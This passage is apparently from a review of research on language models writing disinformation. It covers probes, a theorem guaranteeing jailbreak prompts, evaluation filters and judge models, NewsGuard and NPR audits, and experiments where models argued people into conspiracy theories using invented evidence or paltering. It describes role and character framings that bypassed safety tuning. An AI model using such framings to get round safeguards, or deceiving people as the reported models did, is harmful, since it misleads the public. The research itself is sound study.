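Kumar's team did reduce harmful answers in the categories closest to misleading text, from 43.5 to 15.0 percent for political campaigning and from 36.2 to 4.5 percent for fraud and deception, although each category made up less than 3 percent of the training prompts. These figures come from standard safety tests rather than the attacks, so they show that the tuning covered these topics better but don't show whether the model can resist a particular framing.

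### Recognition without refusal

A model might recognize that an article is false and write it anyway. Kaneko and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether models could recognize their own false articles. They first showed each model a false article or the press report behind it and asked whether the text contained false information. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish false articles from real ones using the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The training used labeled examples, with the hidden states averaged over all the tokens in each article.

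Hidden states were available only for the six open-weight models. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged articles that were false with the share of false articles that the method flagged.

| Model | Stated judgment | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 62.0 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.6 | 70.7 |
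| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 66.0 |

For every model, the probe did better than the model's own answers, and the paper concludes that the models recognize falsehood internally more deeply than their answers show. But the comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on thousands of labeled articles like those in the test, while the models answered without such training.

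The right baseline may also be higher than the 50 that the paper gives for guessing. If half the test set is false and the score is the usual F1 for the false class, calling every article false would score 66.7. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B would then score slightly below the baseline, and only the DeepSeek and Qwen probes would score well above it.

The probe could also score well without detecting falsity. Language models wrote all the false articles and journalists wrote all the true ones, so the probe could separate them by style alone, such as how often certain phrases appear. The articles also date from 2020 and 2021, so some of the real ones may have been in the models' pretraining data, and the probe could be detecting familiarity. A better test would have the same model write both the true and the false versions, then try the probe on events after the model's training data ended.

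Even a probe that passed this test would show only that the hidden states contain the information. The model "knows" that an article is false, in a sense that matters for refusal, only if it can use that information when generating text.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence on this point, though for openly harmful requests. They interrupted replies that had already become harmful and inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn, which is where it usually refuses. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B refused between 79.2 and 93.6 percent of the time with the markers and at most 1.3 percent without them, with no further training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time. Here the information about harm led to a refusal once the model reached a position where it had learned to refuse. This fits the earlier experiments in languages with little training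 data, in which the models' activations separated harmful from harmless requests but the models often did not refuse the harmful ones.

The instructions in the false news tests openly asked for fabrication, so it is clear without a probe that the models had enough information to refuse. Whatever their hidden states contain, the models failed to turn that information into a refusal.

### What the request leaves out

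Some requests would give even a better-trained model no grounds to refuse, a case the explanations so far do not cover. The prompt may not show whether the text would be false or why the user wants it. A request for burglary instructions describes the harm, but a request for an article about contaminated tap water does not show whether the water is contaminated or whether the user runs a bottled water company.

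Waiting for the reply before judging whether a conversation is harmful helps less with misleading text than with other harms. In the 2025 experiments, hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the end of the user's prompt and separated as the reply grew longer. Burglary instructions become more recognizable with every step, but a false article about the water supply may look just like a true one throughout, so more text helps only if the model has some information about the facts.

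Several results on misleading text fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted familiar state propaganda far better than newly fabricated claims, and the plainest prompts worked best for getting propaganda posts.

A missing intent also puts a limit on what any training could achieve. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who send exactly the same request want to deceive. The model must treat them all alike, and refusing does more good than harm only if

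*q* × harm of a deceptive use > (1 − *q*) × value of an honest use

If 2 percent of the people who make a request would use the text to deceive, refusing is justified only if one deceptive use does more than 49 times as much harm as an honest use does good. The wording of a request changes the estimate of that percentage. Most people who say they coach a debate team probably do, so a model that becomes more willing to help after reading that claim may be making a reasonable guess about the average user. The guess gets worse as more propagandists learn to make the same claim, and the model cannot detect that trend from a single conversation.

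This account does not explain every case. Gemini 3.0 Pro rejected well-known health hoaxes in direct requests but wrote them when given a character to play, so it had the information it needed in either wording. The claims would have been false even if the user's purpose was honest, and the model could have added a correction to the character's speech. One of the weaknesses in training must therefore explain the result.

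### Does a bypass always exist?

Better training could reduce several of these weaknesses, but under certain assumptions it cannot remove the problem entirely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under these assumptions, if a tuned model retains any probability of a bad behavior, some prompt will make it behave that way.

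The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Safety tuning makes α small. A prompt *s* changes the balance, because the model continues in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have produced the text so far:

odds of the bad source after *s* = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [P₋(*s*) ÷ P₊(*s*)]

If each sentence of the prompt is more typical of the bad source than of the good one, the odds multiply with every sentence, and a long enough prompt overcomes any starting value of α. The theorem guarantees success with a prompt of this many sentences:

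(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β is the minimum average divergence per sentence between the two sources, and ε is how close the model's behavior must come to that of the bad source. From experiments with Llama models, the researchers estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the guaranteed length is between about one and seven sentences. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds less than one and a half sentences to that length, even at the lowest estimate of β.

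Besides a nonzero probability, the theorem requires the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Otherwise, adding sentences would not keep shifting the odds. The bad source's output must also be bad on average after every possible prompt, and each sentence must have a true score for how good or bad it is. The result applies only to the next sentence the model writes and assumes that the model's weights stay fixed. It does not cover a separate filter that blocks the reply.

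Misleading text fits some of these assumptions poorly. Paltering deceives using only true sentences, so scoring sentences one at a time would miss the deception. Competent fake news imitates real news, which could make β small and the prompt guaranteed to work very long. That length would not make the model safe, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the length needed, and a shorter prompt might work.

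The theorem also does not show that such a prompt is easy to find. The proof builds it by sampling text from the bad source, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge nobody can extract from a real model. For their experiments, they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly as a substitute, then used its sentences as prompts for the ordinary chat version. About three sentences were enough to change the chat model's behavior, and the conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* describe the prompts as tractable. But the method requires a suitable model to retrain. The main example also tested only whether the chat model expressed agreeable attitudes, which is much simpler than writing a convincing false article.

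The proof's prompts also look nothing like the framings that work for disinformation, because they consist of badly behaved text, while a fact-checker or debate coach framing gives the model a respectable setting. GPT-5.5 refused almost every request that opened with a stated intent to manipulate, so a brief display of bad intentions had the opposite effect on that model. The evidence that bypasses are easy to find comes from tests, not from the proof. In one test, character prompts that researchers had written for other models two years earlier bypassed the safety tuning of Gemini 3.0 Pro.

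## How do researchers check that the text is false, fluent and usable?

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to write usable disinformation. If a user asks for an article claiming that a town's clean tap water is poisonous, the model might write it but add that the claim is false, stop mid-sentence, answer in the wrong language or produce an accurate report on water testing. A study that counts only refusals would record each of these replies as successful disinformation. Researchers therefore sort the replies and check some of them against the facts. They increasingly use other language models for both tasks, though these models also make mistakes.

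### Four labels for a reply

Leite and colleagues used four labels for their collection of articles aimed at particular readers. Annotators first set aside any text that was incomplete, incoherent or in the wrong language. They then divided the rest into refusals, articles with a warning and articles without one. Two people fluent in the text's language labeled each of 424 samples, and a third settled disagreements.

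| Label | Meaning | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declined to write the article | 51 | 12.0% |
| Disclaimer | The model wrote the article but added a warning | 24 | 5.7% |
| Full compliance | The model wrote a fluent article with no warning | 270 | 63.7% |
| Bad output | The text was incomplete, incoherent or in the wrong language | 79 | 18.6% |

The compliance rate for these 424 texts depends heavily on the definition:

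- everything except refusals: 373 ÷ 424 = 88%
- articles with or without a warning, leaving out bad output: 294 ÷ 345 = 85%
- articles without a warning, leaving out bad output: 270 ÷ 345 = 78%
- articles without a warning, as a share of all texts: 270 ÷ 424 = 64%

The researchers chose about 100 texts in each language and made sure that every country, generation and political leaning appeared, so these rates describe only the sample, not the whole collection or any one model. The best definition depends on who is using the text. Someone who posts by hand can delete a warning in seconds and ask again after a broken reply, so the higher figures are closer to what that person would experience. The 64 percent figure is the relevant one for someone who posts thousands of texts automatically without reading them.

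Kaneko and colleagues had three models check each reply for garbled text, and discarded the reply if any of them flagged it. When the researchers added a framing to the prompt, the share of garbled replies rose for all nine models they tested, and reached 13.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

None of the four labels covers whether the article is false. Under the published definitions, a fluent article that replaced the false claim with an accurate story without saying so would count as full compliance. In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues had used a more detailed check, in which two team members rated each text from 1 to 5 on six points: whether it was coherent, whether it looked like a news article, how far it agreed with the false narrative, how far it disputed the narrative, whether it offered new arguments for it, and whether it offered new arguments against it. They called a text dangerous if it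 averaged above 3 on coherence, news style, agreement and new supporting arguments. They called it safe if it argued against the narrative or contained a refusal or disclaimer, and neutral otherwise.

Some models wrote articles that presented both sides, and these ratings can identify them. But the ratings also require new arguments, and the models offered fewer of these when the prompt included a paragraph of background, because they reused the arguments in it. An article that faithfully repeats a propagandist's own points could therefore count as neutral, although it may be what the propagandist wanted.

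### Fakes that turn out to be true

A model asked to write a false article can also fail by writing an accurate one. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite genuine news using six prompts. Three asked for false versions, from subtle to blatant, and three asked for faithful ones. The researchers then built a filter called PURIFY to remove supposedly false versions that were accurate and supposedly faithful versions that were not. It compares each new text with the original in four ways.

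1. **Entailment.** One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 voted on whether each new text was logically consistent with the original. Faithful versions had to pass this test and false versions had to fail it.
2. **Factual alignment.** AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the facts in the new text match the original. The researchers kept false versions that scored up to 0.36 and faithful versions that scored at least 0.61.
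3. **BERTScore.** The language model BERT represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities.
4. **Semantic distance.** Another model represents each whole text as one vector. The distance is close to zero if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the texts are about the same thing.

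| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 43,272 |
| Entailment vote | 3,617 | 39,655 |
| AlignScore, false versions too close to the facts | 3,281 | 36,374 |
| AlignScore, faithful versions too far from the facts | 8,707 | 27,667 |
| BERTScore and semantic distance | 0 | 27,667 |

PURIFY removed 15,605 of the original 43,272 texts, or 36 percent. The paper reports 38 percent because it adds two percentages with different bases. The entailment vote removed 8 percent of the original texts, and AlignScore removed 30 percent of the 39,655 that remained, or 28 percent of the original collection.

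Leite and colleagues later cited the 38 percent as the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained detectable hallucinations, meaning invented content. This matters more than the two-point error, because the description fits only the faithful versions that PURIFY removed. PURIFY removed false versions for containing too little invented content, and the total includes both groups.

The paper's finished collection has 16,915 false texts and 10,752 faithful ones. Adding back the texts that AlignScore removed shows that it rejected 16 percent of the false texts it examined and 45 percent of the faithful ones. The researchers used three prompts for each kind, so they probably began with equal numbers of each. If they did, the whole filter removed about 22 percent of the false texts and 50 percent of the faithful ones.

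GPT-3.5-turbo stopped refusing when it was given the role of news curator or investigator, but by PURIFY's standard more than a fifth of the resulting fakes were not usable as fakes. A compliance rate based on refusals alone would have counted them all as successful bypasses. The failures probably don't reflect reluctance to lie, since the model did even worse when the researchers asked for accurate text. Part of that gap may come from the filter, however, because the paper requires a faithful version to entail the original, and a short summary can be accurate without entailing everything in a long article.

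The AlignScore cutoffs are also less objective than they look. The researchers calculated them from the scores in their own collection:

cutoff for false texts = (90th percentile + interquartile range + standard deviation) ÷ 2

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores. If a model's false versions all stayed closer to the truth, the 90th percentile would rise, and so would the cutoff. The value of 0.36 is therefore specific to this collection and is not a general boundary between true and false.

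BERTScore and semantic distance are even less useful for identifying falsehood. BERTScore ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for the false texts and from 0.95 to 1.00 for the faithful ones. The overlap is unsurprising, because changing "clean" to "contaminated" in a report on tap water reverses its message without changing any other word. Researchers can use these two measures to confirm that a text stayed on its subject, but not to determine which version is true.

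PURIFY also needs an accurate original for comparison, so it suits rewritten news but not articles about a claim that was false from the start. It also can't detect paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A story that copied accurate sentences from the original but left out the crucial one would probably get a high alignment score, and PURIFY would then discard it as a failed fake.

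### How well judge models agree with people

Nobody can read 1.6 million articles, so most large studies use a judge model and compare a sample of its labels with people's. Raw agreement can be misleading when most replies belong to one category. If two raters each call 90 percent of replies compliant at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

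κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agreed on 91 percent of these replies would score only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss's kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but for three or more raters. The studies below use several measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Study | Raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
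| Vykopal and colleagues | Two people, on refusals and disclaimers | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 |
| Vykopal and colleagues | People and GPT-4, on refusals and disclaimers | Cohen's kappa | 0.45 |
| Cuevas and colleagues | Two people and GPT-4o, on US texts | Fleiss's kappa | 0.96 |
| Cuevas and colleagues | Two people and GPT-4o, on Indian texts | Fleiss's kappa | 0.65 |
| Leite and colleagues | Two people, on the four labels | Cohen's kappa | 0.54–0.77, depending on language |
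| Kaneko and colleagues | People and three judge models, on harm | Rank correlation | 0.68 |

GPT-4 was a poor judge of refusals and disclaimers in 2023. In the 840 texts that both GPT-4 and human readers labeled, the readers found 38 refusals and 23 disclaimers, while GPT-4 found 24 refusals and 92 disclaimers. GPT-4 also reported 18 refusals or disclaimers where people found none in the output of OPT-IML-Max, a weak model that often continued the prompt instead of answering it. GPT-4 may have mistaken incoherent text for refusals or disclaimers.

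Of the six rating questions, GPT-4's ratings were closest to the human readers' on whether a text agreed with the false narrative (a correlation of 0.71). The correlations were much lower for coherence (0.35) and for the arguments for and against the narrative (0.45 each). GPT-4's average ratings still ranked the models much as people did. Vykopal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can help with overall results but is unreliable for individual texts.

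Agreement looks much better in Cuevas and colleagues' 2025 study. Their judge, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant a refusal, and a 3 meant a neutral text. A 4 or 5 meant a probable or actual violation of the developer's policy and counted as a success. Four of the researchers, two for each country, scored 200 replies by the same criteria.

The lower figure for India came from one cautious coder, since the other agreed with GPT-4o perfectly. If a score of 3 also counted as a success, kappa would rise to 0.985, so the cautious coder seems to have scored some texts as neutral that the other coder and GPT-4o scored as violations. The judge has to make this same distinction, and with only two readers for India it is hard to know which one was right. Cuevas and colleagues still treat the overall agreement as support for using the judge. GPT-4o wrote and answered the requests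 in the main experiment, and it also checked that they were harmful enough and judged all the answers.

Leite and colleagues' kappa of 0.54 to 0.77 measures agreement between two people before a third settled their disputes, so it indicates how hard the labels are to apply. Their judge, Gemma 2 9B, averaged an F1 score of 0.85 against the final human labels, from 0.92 in English to 0.78 in Portuguese. A separate set of rules for identifying bad output averaged an F1 score of 0.83. Every article went through the rules before Gemma, so both steps contribute errors to the final rates.

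Errors like these matter most when a study compares two kinds of prompt. Suppose 80 percent of replies really comply, with or without a reader profile, and the judge labels all of them correctly. If it also wrongly labels as compliant 10 percent of the other replies without a profile and 30 percent with one, the measured rates will be 82 and 86 percent. This false difference is as large as the effect Leite and colleagues measured for reader profiles. If the judge's error rates were the same in both conditions, they could shrink a real difference but not create one. Researchers should therefore check a judge separately on each kind of prompt, as well as in each language.

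### Judging harm

Kaneko and colleagues gave their judges the harder task of rating how harmful false news articles were. Only two of the eight ratings (contradicting the source and being hard to check) bear on falsehood, and only one (resembling professional news) bears on fluency. Readers therefore can't tell from the average of all eight whether a high score comes from falsehood, fluency or an important subject.

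To test the judges, researchers had native speakers compare articles and rank them by harm. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.68 between the judges' rankings and the native speakers'. It was 0.52 for a judge that gave each article one overall score. That judge received descriptions of the eight criteria but no detailed scoring rules, so the rules may account for some of the difference. Three earlier fake news detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.41, but they were designed to tell false news from real news, not to rank it by harm.

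The human annotators also disagreed with each other, agreeing on average 83 percent of the time on a trial set of 32 items per language. If each comparison was a choice between two articles, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa about 0.66. The annotators used the model judges' prompts as guidelines, so the correlation shows that people and models applied the same criteria in a similar way, but not that those criteria capture harm. The test articles came from requests without a role or other framing, so the judges' accuracy on framed requests is less certain.

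The three judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, were also among the nine models tested. Their articles received the three highest harm scores in every condition. More capable models may write more harmful articles, as the paper concludes, but language models may also give their own writing higher scores. The researchers could check for this bias by recalculating each score without the rating from the model that wrote the article.

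### What NewsGuard's audits measure

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests how often chatbots repeat false claims. According to the published method for its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and give each chatbot three prompts about each claim. In the neutral prompt, they ask about the claim without assuming it is true. In the leading prompt, they treat it as true and ask for more details. In the malicious prompt, they try to get the chatbot to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

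Only the malicious prompts resemble the requests in studies of compliance. The other two kinds mainly test whether a chatbot knows the facts or can find them. Some critics have objected that the leading and malicious prompts provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says they are meant to, because some real users want support for what they already believe and others want propaganda. That justifies including all three kinds of prompt, but not combining their results into one figure, because answering an honest question wrongly is a different problem from obeying a propagandist.

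NewsGuard's analysts mark each of a chatbot's 30 replies as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. They count a reply that repeats the claim with only a caution as misinformation, whereas Leite and colleagues did not count an article with a warning as compliance. NewsGuard's "fail rate" includes both misinformation and non-responses. A chatbot that declined a malicious request without correcting the claim would therefore apparently count as a failure, although most studies of safety tuning would count that reply as a success.

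NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. Two audits from the months between, Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), show how much the results vary. The table gives the averages for the 10 or 11 chatbots in each audit.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunk |
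|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, and the share of debunks also rose, by 14 points. Both rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which they had previously done in 31 percent of replies. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes this to developers making chatbots answer more questions and giving them access to the web.

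The result also depends on the months compared. A comparison ending in July 2025 would have shown an increase from 18 to 20 percent. The chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in the following month, so the August claims were probably harder. An example of a hard claim comes from June, when six of the 11 chatbots repeated a story that flight data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. British and Australian news outlets had also published the story, so a chatbot searching the web would have found apparently reliable support.

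Each audit uses only ten claims, with about 30 replies per claim, so its 300 or so replies are far from independent. Under the earlier formula for effective sample size, the 17-point rise between the two Augusts is larger than chance would normally produce if the correlation between replies about the same claim is 0.1, but not if it is 0.2. Figures for single chatbots are even less reliable because each is based on only 30 replies. Axios reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7 to 17 percent, which is an increase from two false replies to five.

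NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time on average, a lower rate than in August 2025. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May 2026, but the public summary of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no average.

These averages don't show how the chatbots handled the malicious prompts. NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted*, a spring 2026 audit of Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, gives separate results for each type of prompt. In French, Le Chat repeated the false claim in response to 1 of 10 neutral prompts, 7 of 10 leading prompts and 9 of 10 malicious ones. The claims came from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes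 the malicious prompts as requests to turn the claims into content ready for social media.

The combined rate of 57 percent makes Le Chat look less reliable than it is for someone asking a neutral question and safer than it is for someone asking for propaganda. The 90 percent rate is imprecise, though, because it comes from only ten malicious prompts. Even if the results were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

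### NPR's test of chatbots and search engines

The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test that left out malicious prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, covers 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question for each narrative. In mid-July, they asked all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

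NPR checked whether each reply began with an accurate answer or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that only 12 of the 180 replies (7 percent) failed completely, which leaves nearly a fifth muddled.

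In one muddled reply, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. NewsGuard's rules count a false claim with only a caution as misinformation, so many of the muddled replies might have failed under them. Google objected that many of the replies NPR called failures gave readers useful context and links, and that the questions did not represent normal use.

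NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. A search failed if every relevant result on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically, which happened in 18 of 120 cases (15 percent). This standard is lenient because a page passed with just one accurate relevant link, even if a reader would probably have clicked on another. By these measures, the chatbots were better than the search engines at answering people who wanted information.

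That result is weak evidence of whether the same chatbots would write propaganda on request. Leaving out the malicious prompts would lower Le Chat's French rate from 57 to 40 percent without any change in the chatbot. NPR and NewsGuard also used narratives that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, which may have made the task easier. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the rest.

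## Does the text change what people believe?

A false article may do little harm if nobody believes it, even if it is fluent and carries no warnings. To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers ask people for their views before and after they see misleading text, or compare them with people who did not see it. Early studies used posts and articles written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In later studies, people talked to a chat model set up to mislead them.

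### Posts and articles by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults about six claims from covert propaganda campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each claim. Among people who had read nothing about a claim, 24.4 percent agreed with it. Agreement was 43.5 percent among those who had read one of GPT-3's articles and 47.4 percent among those who had read the original propaganda.

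Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6 percent, which was not significantly below the figure for the originals. The highest figure in the study was 52.7 percent, from improved prompts and the best of three articles on each topic. That is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best articles by how readers had responded. A propagandist would have to choose before seeing any responses, and some of the chosen articles may have scored well by chance.

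Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge whether tweets on subjects such as vaccines and the flat Earth were accurate. People judged GPT-3's tweets accurate more often than those by Twitter users, both when the tweets were false (11 percent, compared with 8) and when they were accurate (84 percent, compared with 72).

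The difference for false tweets is small, and the participants knew they were looking for falsehoods. Most of the topics were also familiar hoaxes. The survey included only tweets in which GPT-3 had done what the researchers asked, as it did for 80 of 102 disinformation requests. Participants didn't state their beliefs beforehand, so a person who marked a false tweet as accurate may have believed the claim already.

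### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured changes in belief directly in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which covers four experiments with 3,996 American adults. The January 2026 version reported three of the experiments, and a July revision added the fourth.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Common choices included the Kennedy assassination, the origin of COVID-19 and the September 11 attacks. Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation. Participants could leave after two messages and had to stop after ten. Most conversations took five to ten minutes, and the model wrote far more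 than the person did. At the end, participants rated their belief again.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had retrained so that it hardly ever refused. The second used the standard GPT-4o from August 2024. In both, the system prompt instructed the model to argue as a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence.

The retrained model raised belief by almost 14 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions could be due to chance in both experiments, so on average the model misled people about as well as it corrected them.

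People's beliefs changed in different ways that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. The misleading model mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the accurate one persuaded a smaller number to give it up.

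Participants rated the misleading model's arguments as slightly stronger than the accurate model's (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and as containing more new information, and their trust in AI rose more with the misleading model. This may be because it supported an idea they already found partly credible. According to one sentence in the July revision, the accurate model got better ratings when all four experiments are combined, but the paper's discussion still describes the misleading model as better liked. It is therefore unclear whether the misleading model's higher ratings hold for the newer models.

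### What the standard safeguards contributed

The retrained GPT-4o does what the user asks however the request is worded, so it behaves roughly as a model would after a perfect bypass. Standard GPT-4o misled people almost as well and complied just as readily, in about 97 percent of conversations. A bypass would have helped a propagandist very little with this task, because the standard model rarely refused.

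OpenAI's safeguards may still have had a small effect. The retrained model raised belief by 1.8 points more than the standard one, with a margin of error running from 0.8 points less to 4.3 points more. At the top of that range, the safeguards would have prevented just under a third of the increase in belief. The comparison could also understate their effect, because the standard model wrote about 1,250 words per conversation and the retrained one about 820. If longer replies persuade better, the extra length may have offset some restraint in the standard model's arguments.

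GPT-4o's high compliance is more surprising because it was told it could invent evidence. GPT-5 had complied far less when the task was openly called fake news, but this permission had no such effect on GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an older model, and its instruction came in the system prompt, so the experiment tests what a developer can get from the model. Someone typing the same words into ChatGPT might have had a different result.

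Whether a model will argue for a position also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for positions on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. In results from February 2026, GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Most conspiracy theories are much milder than these subjects, and developers may have decided to let models argue for them, as in a debate exercise.

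### An instruction to stay truthful

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues removed standard GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The increase in belief in conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the model's ability to argue against them did not change noticeably.

One reason for the drop is that the model complied less often. It failed to argue for the theory in 14.8 percent of conversations, compared with 0.5 percent when asked to argue against it. The researchers read 60 of the failed conversations and found that the model often began to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations, belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points.

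The model's arguments also became weaker when it did comply. In those conversations it had 64 percent of the effect of the unconstrained model, or about 7.6 points. The two parts together come close to the measured result:

0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

With full compliance but equally weak arguments, the increase would have been about 7.6 points. The weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4.3 points of the 7.3-point drop, and the failures to comply account for the other 3. The paper's discussion attributes the drop "largely" to the failures, but on these figures they explain only about two-fifths of it.

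The conversations in which the model complied are not a random selection. Honest arguments were probably easier for the model to produce for theories with some real evidence behind them. If so, 7.6 points overstates how much true statements could raise belief in a typical theory. The third experiment also used different participants, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, but this is unlikely to matter much because age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

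### Misleading people with true statements

Under the truth constraint, the model could still raise belief by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, although it could no longer make up a document. It could select suggestive facts, omit the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side so that the reader infers a false connection. The bottled-water seller's advertisement misleads in the same way.

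Even the unconstrained models made mostly accurate claims. A language model with web access checked the claims in each conversation and rated as false 26.5 percent of the retrained GPT-4o's claims supporting conspiracy theories and 11.8 percent of those against them. Some of the false claims were presumably restatements of the theory itself, because the researchers counted those along with the evidence for it.

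Costello and colleagues then looked only at the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief rose by 10.7 points in those conversations in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The second and third increases are close to the averages for all conversations in those experiments. The groups are small (about 95 to 130 people each), and the researchers could not assign people to them at random. Still, if false statements caused most of the rise in belief, the effect should have been much weaker in these conversations.

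Some of this may not be deception. Some conspiracy theories are open questions or may be true, and the participants' choices included the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A person who becomes more confident in that theory after reading accurate evidence has not clearly been misled. The experiments measure how far people moved toward a theory, and whether that took them further from the truth depends on which theory they chose.

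Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, since every claim can be true while the conclusion is false. A truth constraint that covered only individual claims would therefore allow paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. To prevent this, the model would also have to consider what a reader will conclude.

### Four newer models

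The fourth experiment, run for the July 2026 revision, compared four newer models. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 through an API with the developers' default safety settings. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through, so the Gemini figures mix two versions. The system prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence.

The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

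| Model | Complied | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini all raised belief more than GPT-4o had, made false claims far more often, and wrote about twice as much. GPT-5.2 was instructed to argue for the theory, but it argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and explicitly refused in 15.6 percent. Its participants believed their theories less afterward.

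A study that counted only explicit refusals would have put GPT-5.2's compliance rate at about 84 percent, four times the real figure. GPT-5.2's behavior fits OpenAI's safe-completion training. Costello and colleagues compare it to their truth constraint, but the effect on compliance was much stronger. GPT-4o still complied 85 percent of the time when told to be truthful, whereas GPT-5.2 complied only 21 percent of the time when told that it could lie.

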